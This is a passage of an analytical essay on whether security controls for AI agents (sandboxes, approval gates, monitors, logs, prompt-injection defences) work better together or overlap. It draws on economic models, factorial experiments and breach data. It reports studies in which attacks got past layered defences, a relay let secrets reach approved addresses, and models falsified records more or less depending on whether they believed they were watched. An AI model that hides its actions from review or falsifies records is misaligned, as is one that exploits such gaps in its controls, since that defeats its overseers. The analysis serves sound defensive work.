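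The same problem weakens deterrence, which works only on people who expect to be identified. Suppose an employee could gain $5,000 by using the agent to copy customer data, and would lose $50,000 if caught. If the employee weighs only these amounts, the log deters them once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10 percent. If security staff always recognise misuse in the sessions they review, reviewing one session in eight at random is enough to deter this employee, but reviewing one in 20 is not. If several people and their agents share an account, even reviewing every session may not identify the person responsible.

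Deterrence also covers fewer dangers than the other uses of a log. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and an outside attacker may be impossible to identify or punish. A misaligned agent that expects a review might behave better, but it might also make its actions look routine.

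## When a second control lowers protection

Two substitutes still prevent more loss together than either does alone. But a second control can leave a company worse off, even if it costs nothing to install, because it may block useful work or change how attackers and staff behave. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) models this for a company that can install a firewall, an intrusion-detection system, both or neither. A revised version with the same main results appeared in 2009 as *Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies*.

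### The company and its users

The firewall blocks outsiders who look untrustworthy. The intrusion-detection system, or detector, monitors everyone who has access and raises an alarm when someone's activity looks like an attack. It doesn't stop anyone, so an employee has to investigate. In the model, an investigation always reveals whether the activity was an attack.

In the paper's example, 500 of every 1,000 users are employees, 50 are outsiders with legitimate business and 450 are outsiders without any. Anyone who gets in can choose to hack. With the example's figures read as dollars, the payoffs are:

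| What happens | Company | User |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate user behaves | +$50 | 0 |
| An illegitimate outsider gets in and behaves | 0 | 0 |
| A user hacks and escapes | −$100 | +$8 |
| A user hacks and gets caught | −$50 | −$2 |

In the paper's symbols, a well-behaved legitimate user is worth ω = 50, a hack does damage d = 100, and catching the hacker recovers a share φ = 0.5 of that damage. An investigation costs c = 2. Hacking is worth μ = 8 to the user, and the penalty is β = 10.

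Neither control is accurate. Let P_D be the share of bad cases that a control catches and P_F the share of innocent cases that it wrongly blocks or flags. A stricter setting raises both, along the curve

P_D = (P_F)ʳ

where r lies between 0 and 1, and a lower r means a better control. The detector in the example has r = 0.5, so P_D is the square root of P_F. If the company accepts false alarms about 25 percent of innocent users, it catches 50 percent of hackers. To catch 80 percent, it has to accept false alarms about 64 percent.

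### How the hacker and the company settle

A user gains from hacking unless the chance of getting caught is at least μ/β, or 80 percent. Investigating a user is worth its $2 cost if the chance that the user has hacked is at least c/(φd), or 4 percent, because a 4 percent chance of recovering $50 is worth $2. If nobody hacked, the company would stop investigating, and then everyone would hack. Without a detector, the two sides therefore settle at a point where the company investigates a random 80 percent of users and 4 percent of users hack, because neither side can then gain by changing course.

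Now suppose the company adds the detector, set to catch 80 percent of hackers. It investigates every alarm and nobody else, so a hacker still has an 80 percent chance of getting caught. The share of users who hack falls to

cP_F / [φdP_D − c(P_D − P_F)]

which is 3.2 percent here. Hacking falls because alarms make investigation more targeted. When 3.2 percent of all users hack, 4 percent of those who trigger an alarm are hackers, which is just enough to justify checking them. The detector is worth $990 per 1,000 users, and this setting, with P_D equal to μ/β, is the best one. It still produces 24 false alarms for every real one. The model's investigators cope with that, but approval fatigue suggests that real ones might not.

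A more lenient detector makes things worse. If it catches only 50 percent of hackers, investigating every alarm is not enough to deter them, so the company must also check some users who triggered no alarm. Those extra checks are worth the cost only if at least 4 percent of the users without alarms are hackers. Since the alarms have already picked out half of the hackers but only a quarter of the innocent users, the share of hackers among all users has to rise to 5.9 percent to reach that threshold. The company loses about $1,340 per 1,000 users compared with having no detector, even if it shuts all outsiders out. It would like to ignore the alarms, but hackers know that it will check them first. In the model, adding a detector that catches a share of hackers below μ/β to a firewall always leaves the company worse off than the firewall alone.

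### Two useful controls that conflict

Two controls can also conflict even if each is useful alone. Suppose the company sets its firewall so strictly that it stops 86 percent of illegitimate outsiders but also 60 percent of legitimate ones. The firewall alone is worth $220 per 1,000 users, and the well-configured detector alone is worth $990. Together they are worth $880, which is $110 less than the detector alone.

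| The firewall's effect per 1,000 users | Hacking and investigation costs avoided | Legitimate business lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | $1,660 | $1,440 | +$220 |
| With the detector | $1,340 | $1,450 | −$110 |

The detector makes each person who gets in less likely to hack, so keeping people out prevents fewer hacks but still loses about as much legitimate business as before.

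The strict firewall leaves the company worse off overall, but it still reduces hacking from 32 to 19 hacks per 1,000 users. A security team judged only on breaches would therefore keep both controls. The lenient detector, by contrast, increases hacking.

### The best settings

If the company sets both controls optimally, they never conflict. Whether they are then complements or substitutes depends mainly on the cost of letting outsiders in relative to the benefit:

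Λ = (c/φ) / [ζω(1 − c/(φd))]

where ζ is the share of outsiders who are legitimate, 10 percent in the example. Below 1, the company would let outsiders in even without controls, and the two controls are always substitutes.

The exact boundary uses k, the detector's P_D divided by its P_F. With P_D, P_F and r now referring to the firewall, the controls are substitutes when Λ is below the smaller of

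k and (1 − P_F) / [1 − ζP_F − (1 − ζ)P_D]

The controls are complements when Λ is above that value but below k/[r + (1 − r)ζ]. Above this upper limit, the company should deny outside access and use only the detector. Roughly, the controls are substitutes if either one alone would make outside access worthwhile, and complements if the two together would but at least one alone would not.

In the example, Λ is 0.83. If a legitimate user is worth $20 instead of $50, Λ rises to 2.08, and the controls change from substitutes to complements.

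| Value of a legitimate user | Firewall alone | Detector alone | Both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $690 | $990 | $1,490 | −$190 |
| $20 | $50 | $460 | $600 | +$90 |

At $20, the company would exclude all outsiders if it had no controls or only the detector. With both controls, it can let some of them in, and the business they bring is part of the controls' joint value.

The best firewall is more permissive when the company also has a detector. If each legitimate user is worth $50, the firewall should stop 55 percent of illegitimate outsiders and 13 percent of legitimate ones when it works alone, but 49 and 10 percent alongside the detector. Keeping the stand-alone setting after adding the detector would cost only about $10 per 1,000 users in this example. The detector's best setting is the same with or without the firewall, because the firewall imposes no penalty and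 so doesn't affect anyone's decision to hack after getting in.

### From firewalls to AI agents

For an AI agent, a sandbox can play the role of the firewall, and a monitor that sends alarms to a human reviewer can play the role of the detector. False positives are a problem here too. A sandbox that blocks most websites may stop a coding agent from leaking a credential, but it may also stop the agent from downloading a library it needs. If a reviewer would catch and reverse most harmful actions anyway, the strictest sandbox settings may do more harm by blocking useful work than they prevent.

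This depends on how much of the damage a reviewer can reverse. If catching a hacker recovered less than 2 percent of the $100 damage, a $2 investigation would always cost more than it recovered, and the detector would be worthless. Very little of the damage from a leaked customer database can be reversed, so a monitor that reacts after the leak is a poor reason to loosen the sandbox.

The model also leaves out that a sandbox can make the check behind it more accurate. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an automatic approver called Caper, which runs each command in a sandboxed copy of the workspace and then judges its actual effects. On tasks that hid the harm inside the tools a command called, 7.8 percent of outcomes were harmful with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 percent with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0 percent of safe versions of the same tasks.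 In the model's terms, the sandbox lowers the approver's r, which tends to make the sandbox and the approver complements.

The analogy is weakest on deterrence. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume a hacker who weighs the penalty, and they warn that a detector may be worth less where penalties are hard to enforce. *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra, 2002), which presents an earlier version of the model, also relies on laws that punish intruders.

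Suppose instead that 4 percent of users hack whatever the company does, as an agent might if it ignored penalties. The detector that caught 80 percent of hackers is now worth $310 per 1,000 users instead of $990, because it only recovers damage and no longer prevents hacking. The lenient setting, which catches 50 percent of hackers, is now the best one at $480, even though it backfired against calculating hackers.

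The strict firewall also no longer conflicts with the detector in this example. Adding it to the detector that catches 80 percent now brings a net gain of about $100. Conflict is still possible at even stricter settings, because the detector still reduces the damage from whoever gets in. The firm also has less reason to loosen the firewall. With the detector at its new best setting, the best firewall stops 52 percent of illegitimate outsiders, about halfway between the two earlier figures.

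### Whether penalties deter agents

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared prevention with deterrence in a simulated town of ten agents that could steal, intimidate, punch and commit arson. Blocking these actions before they took effect necessarily brought crime to zero. Punishing agents afterwards worked much less well. In the study where agents could report crimes from anywhere, an agent typically committed another crime within one simulated hour of its punishment.

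One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 punishments in that study. Its instructions told it to create conflict, including physical confrontations, and its reasoning treated reports against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. The other agents may have been deterred. In an earlier study from the same paper, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when reports led to punishment only some of the time, and 9 when signed records proved every valid report. Anchor's crimes rose from 152 to about 250 in both enforcement conditions. All the agents used Grok models, and the researchers helped design the record system they tested.

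*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect. Its agents ran competing firms and could collude by dividing a market. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without rules but only 5.6 percent when a monitoring program issued warnings, fines and suspensions. A written ban without enforcement had no reliable effect. The agents were trying to maximise profit, and the fines took up to a whole round's worth of it. Every round, the agents also received a notice of their status and the possible penalties.

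The difference between Anchor and the profit-seeking firms suggests that a penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with the agent's goal and the agent knows about it. Even then, the effect may be small. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that in a game where players contribute to a shared pot, letting them punish each other raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 but slightly lowered those of AI agents.

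Warning models that someone may check their work has also had weak effects. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks such as filling in tax records. Telling a model that someone might check its record made no difference in 23 of 35 combinations of model and task, reduced false records in seven and increased them in five. However, models rarely falsified records in that version of the tasks, so there was little falsification to deter. In another version, telling models that they were in an evaluation cut the average rate of false records from 32.4 to 25.4 percent, though the effect varied between repeats.

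It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for a coding agent, which earns no profit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests rejecting an agent's outputs or restricting its access. If the agent is indifferent to these measures, they can still prevent harm, but as barriers rather than deterrents. A company should therefore not loosen a sandbox on the assumption that monitoring deters its agent, unless it has tested this on that agent.

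### When people relax one check because of another

People may also check less carefully when they know that another control is in place. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested 42 students who looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others believed they were double-checking a robot, which marked every defect correctly for most of the session and then missed five. Those checking after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups spent about as long on each picture and looked at about as much of it, so those checking after the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they looked at. A company that measured only the time spent reviewing would miss this difference.

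When people relax this much, a second check still helps, but less than it otherwise would. The robot found about 95 percent of all defects. If the students left its correct marks in place, a student and the robot together found about 98 percent, compared with about 80 percent for a student alone.

More generally, suppose a person catches a share q of harm alone but only q′ of what remains after a new control has stopped a share p. Adding the control lowers protection if

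p + (1 − p)q′ < q

With the students' figures for the five missed defects, q is 0.84 and q′ is 0.66, so the robot would have done net harm only if it caught less than about half of the defects. But people might not relax as much with such a poor partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier studies in which people did not reduce their effort with a moderately reliable partner and sometimes worked harder with a bad one. So an unreliable control is more dangerous when people believe it is reliable.

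Adding a sandbox could lower protection if it makes people less attentive. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 82.2 percent of survey respondents said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment. This is sensible for actions that the sandbox makes harmless. But suppose an engineer catches 60 percent of harm without a sandbox, and with one she is less attentive and catches only 30 percent of the harm it doesn't stop. If the sandbox covers only shell commands and stops 20 percent of the harm, total protection falls from 60 to 44 percent. The sandbox would have to stop at least 43 percent to make up for her reduced attention.

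The survey records what people say they would do, not whether they miss more harmful requests. Reviewers can also use the attention they save on something else. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), interviewees said automatic checks for minor code faults let them concentrate on broader questions that AI handles less well. An engineer who stops reading routine commands inside a sandbox might likewise spend that time checking emails to customers, which the sandbox doesn't make safe.

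## Testing combinations of controls in AI agents

Economists usually test for complements using records of what organisations chose to do. A co-adoption test checks whether organisations that use one practice are more likely to use another. A performance test checks whether organisations with both practices gain more than the sum of the gains seen in organisations with only one or the other. The steel study relied on a performance test.

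Co-adoption is most informative when managers know which practices work well together and choose accordingly, whereas a performance test needs some managers to choose badly, so that there are poor combinations to compare with good ones. *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices* (Masschelein and Moers, 2020) derives both tests from one model of a firm. In that model, if every firm chose perfectly, we could learn nothing about the practices from differences in profit.

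### How one hidden trait can mislead both tests

Organisations also differ in ways that researchers can't see, including how much they would gain from each practice. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) shows that these differences can bias both tests.

Suppose that 200 companies run similar coding agents and would lose the same amount each year without controls. Half of them have skilled security staff. A sandbox saves a skilled company $40,000 and any other company $10,000. An approval gate saves the same amounts, and neither control changes how much the other saves. Skilled companies adopt each control 80 percent of the time, and the other companies adopt each 20 percent of the time. Every company decides on the two controls separately.

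| | Both controls | Sandbox only | Gate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled companies | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Other companies | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Average saving | $76,500 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 0 |

A researcher who didn't know which companies were skilled would find that 68 had both controls, although only 50 would if companies adopted each control independently. The companies with both also save $26,500 more than the two separate savings combined. By both tests, the controls look like complements, but the true interaction effect is zero at every company. The tests give the wrong answer because the companies with both controls are mostly the ones that get more out of any control.

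Agreement between the tests is only weak evidence that they are right, because the same hidden trait can bias both in the same direction. According to Athey and Stern, that direction depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the hidden gains from them are related. If the companies that gained most from a sandbox gained least from a gate, the same calculation would make these independent controls look like substitutes.

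Athey and Stern propose estimating adoption and performance together, using a factor that affects adoption but is unrelated to the hidden gains. For example, a cloud provider might make sandboxes free in some regions for its own reasons. If companies there also adopted more approval gates, that would be evidence that the two controls are complements, since making a control cheaper makes its complements more attractive.

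Without such an event, researchers have to choose between imperfect tests. In simulations by Masschelein and Moers, the performance test too often indicated that practices were complements when they weren't. The co-adoption test did better, even when a hidden factor affected both practices, so Masschelein and Moers generally recommend it. But it can't distinguish the skilled companies in the example from companies that adopt both controls because the controls work better together.

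### Which controls agent projects have

Data on the adoption of agent controls are scarce. The April 2026 study by Hu covers 70 public agent projects, 67 of them open source. AI agents helped search the code, and people made the final judgements. When researchers rechecked 15 projects, they agreed with 94 percent of the original entries.

| Isolation | Share of projects | Audit trail | Share of projects |
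|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process | 45% | Basic logs | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured records | 20% |
| WebAssembly sandbox | 7% | Tamper-evident records | 5% |

Projects often adopt only some controls. Since 40 percent of projects have no audit trail and only 17 percent have no isolation, at least 23 percent isolate their agents without keeping an audit trail.

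Hu also reports that all the projects with container isolation had a policy engine (software that checks proposed actions against rules), compared with 23 percent of the other projects. Hu gives a support of 0.89, which is the share of all projects that have both features, and a lift of 3.4, which is that share divided by the share expected if the features were independent.

These figures can't be right. Only 31 percent of projects use containers, so at most 31 percent can have both containers and a policy engine. The lift is also too high. If all of the container projects and 23 percent of the rest have policy engines, then about 47 percent of all projects do:

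0.31 + 0.69 × 0.23 ≈ 0.47

The lift is then 0.31 / (0.31 × 0.47), or about 2.1. The two reported figures also contradict each other. If 89 percent of projects had both features, the lift could not exceed 1/0.89, or about 1.1. The figures for at least two of the three other relationships in Hu's summary fail the same check. Hu has kept the project-level data internal, so outsiders can't recount them.

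If the 100 and 23 percent figures are correct, containers and policy engines still strongly tend to appear in the same projects, but this doesn't show that they work better together. Project size could also explain the pattern. Large projects in the study made an average of 6.2 of the design choices that Hu tracked, while small ones made 2.3. A large project may add both controls because it has more staff or more demanding customers. The study also has no data on incidents, so it can't be used to test how well the controls perform.

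### A factorial test with two controls

A factorial test avoids the problem of hidden traits because the researcher decides which controls the agent has. Covering all four controls takes 16 configurations. If h is the share of runs in which harm occurs, the interaction effect of two controls is

h(A only) + h(B only) − h(neither) − h(both)

A positive result means that the controls are complements.

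*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested a coding agent with a sandbox and an automatic approval gate that checked each proposed action against rules. The study counted it as harm if the agent leaked a planted secret, contacted a forbidden service or changed a protected file. In the larger of the two main tests, each configuration ran twice on 18 tasks with an attack and 12 ordinary tasks.

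| Controls | Attacked runs with harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Gate only | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with a relay | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox had no network access, so every ordinary task that involved an upload failed. In the version with both controls, a relay outside the sandbox sent any message that the gate approved, which restored the uploads. But the gate checked only each message's destination, so an attacker could get the agent to send a secret to an approved address.

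The interaction effect on harm is (6 + 0 − 12 − 4)/36, or −28 percentage points, so the controls are substitutes by this measure. The interaction effect on completed tasks is positive, however, because the sandbox alone cut completion by 50 percentage points, but adding it to the gate, with the relay, did not reduce it.

Whether the controls are complements overall depends on how much a company values completed work relative to avoiding attacks. Suppose one task in 100 involves an attack. With these rates, the controls are complements if the loss from a successful attack is less than the value of about 180 completed tasks, and substitutes if it is greater.

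The relay also makes this an imperfect factorial test, because it is a third component. In a smaller test, Singh and Srinivasa combined a different gate and sandbox without a relay. Harm occurred in 10 of 12 attacked runs with neither control, in none of 12 with the sandbox alone, and in none of the nine runs with valid results that used both. Because no harm occurred with the sandbox alone, adding the gate couldn't reduce it further.

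The same floor effect limits other tests. *MutMem* (2026), a study of protections for agents' stored memories, tested several layers of protection in sequence. One layer removed all the poisoned entries from the memories the agent would have used, so a later layer had nothing left to withhold. The study therefore gives no estimate of the later layer's effect. A stronger attack might have got past the earlier layer and shown whether the later one helped.

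Estimating interaction effects also takes a lot of data, because each estimate combines the errors of four measured rates. With 100 runs per configuration and harm in about half of them, the margin of error for an interaction effect is about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 1,500 runs per configuration. Testing all 16 configurations uses runs efficiently, since every run contributes to the estimate of the average interaction effect for all six pairs.

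### Defences against injection, alone and combined

The most complete data come from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, who tested 13 defences against prompt injection in 66 configurations. They chose five sets of four defences and tested all 16 subsets of each set, a full factorial design. They ran each configuration 40 times normally and 240 times under attack on AgentDojo, an office-style benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

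Only two of the 13 defences closely resemble the controls discussed so far. One restricts which tools the agent can use, like a permission scope, and the other uses a model to check each proposed tool call, like an automatic approval gate. The rest mark, filter or rewrite text.

| Defences | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Markers inside outside text | 2.5% | 67.5% |
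| Tool-call check | 0.8% | 57.5% |
| Markers and tool-call check | 0.4% | 72.5% |
| Delimiters around outside text | 11.2% | 92.5% |
| Tool restriction | 4.2% | 52.5% |
| Delimiters and tool restriction | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| SecInfer, a content check | 12.9% | 70.0% |
| Delimiters and SecInfer | 4.6% | 77.5% |

In these tests, some defences worked well on their own. The tool-call check alone stopped 94 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and tool restriction alone stopped 68 percent. Both made the agent less useful, but adding a text defence to either one recovered much of the lost work.

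Chen and colleagues compare each pair of controls with the better control in that pair, but their figures can also be used to calculate interaction effects. Markers and the tool-call check are clear substitutes, with an interaction effect of −10.4 percentage points.

The pattern is similar across two of the sets of four controls. One set contains markers, the tool-call check and two programs that clean the text that tools return. The other contains task reminders, an injection filter, the tool restriction and one of the cleaning programs. Of the twelve pairs in these two sets, ten are substitutes, and the other two have effects of half a point or less.

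Delimiters and SecInfer are the most interesting exception. Delimiters alone reduced attack success by 2.1 points and SecInfer alone by 0.4, but together they reduced it by 8.7, which is 6.2 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The strong claim about partial sets predicts this pattern. However, the margin of error is about 8 points if the runs are independent, and on a second benchmark with another model, an agent using both controls completed only 5 percent of ordinary tasks.

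Defences can also interfere with each other. With markers, the tool-call check and both cleaning programs in place, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. If the losses each defence caused on its own had added up, it would have completed 12. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences. In one case from their wider tests, the markers changed a file's identifier from "3" to a longer string, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist.

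Such interactions depend on the particular software as much as on the types of control. When the researchers preserved information about where cleaned text had come from, completion of ordinary tasks rose from 5 to 35 percent, and still no attack succeeded. Two other models completed 47.5 and 50 percent of these tasks under the same set of controls without this fix.

All these figures come from attacks that stayed the same in every configuration. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks for three specific combinations. These succeeded 8 percent of the time against delimiters with tool restriction, 8 percent against the set with both cleaning programs, and 11 percent against the tool-call check with one cleaner, up from at most 0.4 percent. They did not run the same kind of test on each defence alone. That comparison would matter most, because controls are most likely to be complements when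 attackers can switch to an unguarded route.

Other factorial tests also find overlap. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three layers of protection for a system that answers questions from a library of documents. Filtering the documents contributed 0.435 to the outcome score by itself but only 0.148 when another layer checked the answers, because the filter removed poisoned passages that the answer check would have rejected anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested all eight combinations of three components on 1,167 matched cases and attributed most of the security gain to the component that checked each action's effects against what the user had authorised.

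Testing each defence separately isn't enough to show how well they work together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined defences that stop chatbots from answering harmful requests. It tested four pairs, and none let through fewer attacks than the stronger defence in the pair did alone. In another test, attacks got past a stack of six layers 6.3 percent of the time, compared with the 1.3 percent expected from each layer's separate results.

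### What remains unknown without single-control tests

Many studies add controls one after another or switch a whole bundle on and off. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system in steps and tested it on 117 attempts to get harmful commands past its rules.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 100% |
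| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 100% |
| Fuller gate with file checks and an audit log | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same with a sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The table doesn't show whether the sandbox complements the other controls or substitutes for them, because it has no row for the sandbox alone. Adding the sandbox to the other controls reduced attack success by 23 points. If the sandbox alone would have reduced it by 10 points, it is a complement, with an interaction effect of 13 points, but if it would have reduced it by 60, it is a substitute, with an effect of −37.

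In a separate test, Jing ran 88 harmful commands with the sandbox on and off, and the sandbox stopped 45 of them, or 51 percent. If the sandbox alone also prevented 51 points in the main benchmark, it would be a substitute for the other controls, with an effect of about −28. But the result may not carry over, because the test used a different selection of commands and turning off the sandbox also turned off an approval step.

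Testing only a whole bundle of controls reveals even less about its parts. In *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, Hong, She and colleagues added several kinds of guardrails, which are fixed rules, to agents' tools. In airline customer service tasks with GPT-5, the share of runs that broke at least one enforceable airline rule fell from 20 percent to zero, while task completion went from 68 to 70 percent. The fall to zero was guaranteed because the tools rejected any action that broke those rules. The study did not test each kind of guardrail separately. Simple checks on the inputs to tools might have provided most of the benefit, since they could enforce 81 percent of the enforceable airline rules, but those rules did not necessarily account for most of the violations.

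Researchers often remove one control at a time from a full set instead. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) tests permission filtering, validation and user confirmation only as a bundle, but plans to test removing each one. Removing a control shows what it adds to the others, which can be very different from what it achieves alone. If two independent barriers on the same route each stop 80 percent of harm, removing either one raises the remaining harm from 4 to 20 percent, a difference of only 16 points, although each would stop 80 percent alone. If detection and response each work 80 percent of the time, together they stop 64 percent of harm. Removing either one loses all of that protection, although neither stops any harm alone.

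The result also depends on how researchers remove a control. When they switch off a gate, the requests it would have judged can be allowed, blocked or sent to another check. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that this choice, together with what counted as a block, changed the measured contribution of one component 56-fold. It reviewed 19 layered defences and found an explicit account of what happened to those requests for only one.

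None of these experiments tests a sandbox, a permission scope, an approval gate and a log in all 16 combinations. Logs are especially hard to include because a benchmark run usually ends before anyone could read the log and respond. Adding a log would therefore leave attack success unchanged in every combination, and its measured interaction effects would be zero. A fairer test would run the agent on many tasks, let someone review the log and revoke credentials or change rules between tasks, and compare total losses across combinations.

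## What breach records show

AI agents are too new for anyone to have long records of which controls prevented harm. Ordinary computer security has such records, including insurance claims, surveys and incident reports, and many of the companies in them had adopted only some of the recommended controls.

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, collected studies that compare organisations' controls with what later happened to those organisations. To qualify, a study had to use data from real systems that faced real attackers, examine security controls or procedures, and measure an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. These rules excluded mathematical models and narrow technical tests, such as whether an antivirus program recognises a particular virus. Eighteen studies qualified, eleven from industry and seven from academia, with 128 estimates in total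 of how a control or procedure relates to an outcome. The studies measured such different things that Woods and Seymour couldn't average the estimates, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked high across studies.

Attack surface management ranked first among the controls associated with fewer incidents. It reduces what an attacker can reach through hardening, such as closing unused network ports or replacing weak default settings. Prompt patching of software flaws ranked second. In data from the insurer Coalition, customers with an unresolved critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to file a claim. Monitoring, identity management and multi-factor authentication were also associated with fewer incidents.

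This ranking is mildly encouraging for sandboxes and permission scopes, since they also reduce what an attacker can reach. But attack surface depends partly on the size of the business. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. The ranking is also biased towards what researchers can measure. Anyone can scan a company's servers from outside and find open ports or missing patches, but only people the company lets in can see its internal controls. Woods and Seymour therefore warn against reading much into the lack of evidence for a particular control. Their ranking includes nothing that closely resembles an approval gate.

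### One control at a time

The review's most striking figures come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker that also sells advice on cyber risk, matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with insurance claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the claim rate of organisations without the control by the rate of those with it. A result of 2 means organisations without the control were twice as likely to have a claim.

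| Control | Ratio of claim rates | Organisations with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening, with software that enforces the settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Privileged access management, which limits administrator rights | 2.92 | 35% |
| Endpoint monitoring on individual computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Logging and monitoring, with alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| Multi-factor authentication in all three places asked about | 1.44 | not given |

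The ratio for hardening does not necessarily contradict the view that a single control achieves little. It depends on the 4 percent of organisations that lacked hardening, and an organisation without such a common control probably lacked several others too. Across all industries, 9.6 percent of organisations had an incident that year. If that average applies to the organisations that answered the hardening question, about 45 percent of those without hardening had an incident, compared with 8 percent of the rest.

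Marsh McLennan tested each control without accounting for the others. It warns that the controls are "correlated in actual practice", so the ratios can't be added or multiplied. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 companies have both hardening and monitoring, 100 have only hardening, 100 have only monitoring and 400 have neither. The risk of a claim is 20 percent with neither control, and each control halves it whether or not the other is present, so the risk is 10 percent with one and 5 percent with both.

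The 500 companies with hardening then have 30 claims, a rate of 6 percent. The 500 without it have 90 claims, a rate of 18 percent. The rate is three times as high without hardening, although hardening only halves the risk. Part of the difference comes from monitoring, which four fifths of the companies with hardening have, compared with one fifth of the others.

Very different controls could produce exactly the same two rates:

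| How the two controls work | Risk with neither | Risk with one | Risk with both | Ratio for hardening | Interaction effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each halves the risk | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3 | −5 |
| Each is useless alone | 18% | 18% | 3% | 3 | +15 |
| Either does the whole job | 21% | 6% | 6% | 3 | −15 |

In the second row, hardening appears to have a large effect but has none on its own. In the third, it cuts the risk by a factor of 3.5 on its own, a larger effect than it appears to have. Marsh McLennan's ratios therefore neither support nor refute the idea that controls are complements. Marsh McLennan could test this by calculating claim rates for all four combinations of two controls, though few organisations would be in the groups without hardening.

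The questionnaire answers may also be too favourable. Insurers now require many of these controls, which gives organisations a reason to say they have them.

Several studies in the review found that a score combining many security indicators predicted incidents better than the individual indicators did. This would happen even if the controls didn't interact, because each indicator gives some information about how carefully a company runs its network, and adding them up gives more. The finding therefore doesn't show that controls work better as a whole system.

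### Having a control and running it well

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Their two highest-ranked controls depend on routine work by administrators, who have to install patches quickly and keep settings safe. The argument is partly indirect, because companies could only answer yes or no to the question about hardening, which produced the largest ratio in Marsh McLennan's study.

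More recent data compare companies that have the same control but use it differently. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations whose multi-factor authentication resists phishing were 9 percent less likely to have a breach than those with other versions. For endpoint detection and response, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack, the likelihood of a breach fell by a further 10 percent with each additional 25 percent of workstations and laptops covered.

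By 2025, having a control no longer distinguished many companies from their competitors. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), which draws on the same Marsh research, reports that in two years the share of organisations with endpoint detection rose from 82 to 91 percent, and the share with a target time for patching critical flaws from 53 to 89 percent.

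The endpoint figures also apply to another kind of partial adoption, in which a company has a control on only some of its computers. If each step in coverage removes 10 percent of the remaining risk, covering every computer reduces the risk by 34 percent and covering half of them reduces it by 19 percent, slightly more than half the benefit. If attackers could always find an unprotected computer, almost all of the benefit would instead come from covering the last few. Marsh's figure seems to be evidence for gradual gains, but it is the same 10 percent for every step, which could be an average that hides a much larger effect at the end.

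Marsh also found that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious cyber event. This is surprising because most of a response plan applies after attackers have got in. Marsh suggests that the exercises lead companies to improve their other controls. A practised team might also stop an intrusion before it does enough damage for an insurance claim, in which case rehearsal would complement whatever control detected the intrusion.

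The companies that rehearse may instead be more careful in general. Woods and Seymour describe a similar pattern in ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent for organisations without it. Multi-factor authentication is a login check and doesn't help anyone recover encrypted files, so the difference probably reflects other precautions that careful organisations take, such as preparing for recovery.

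### Why login checks protect accounts better than companies

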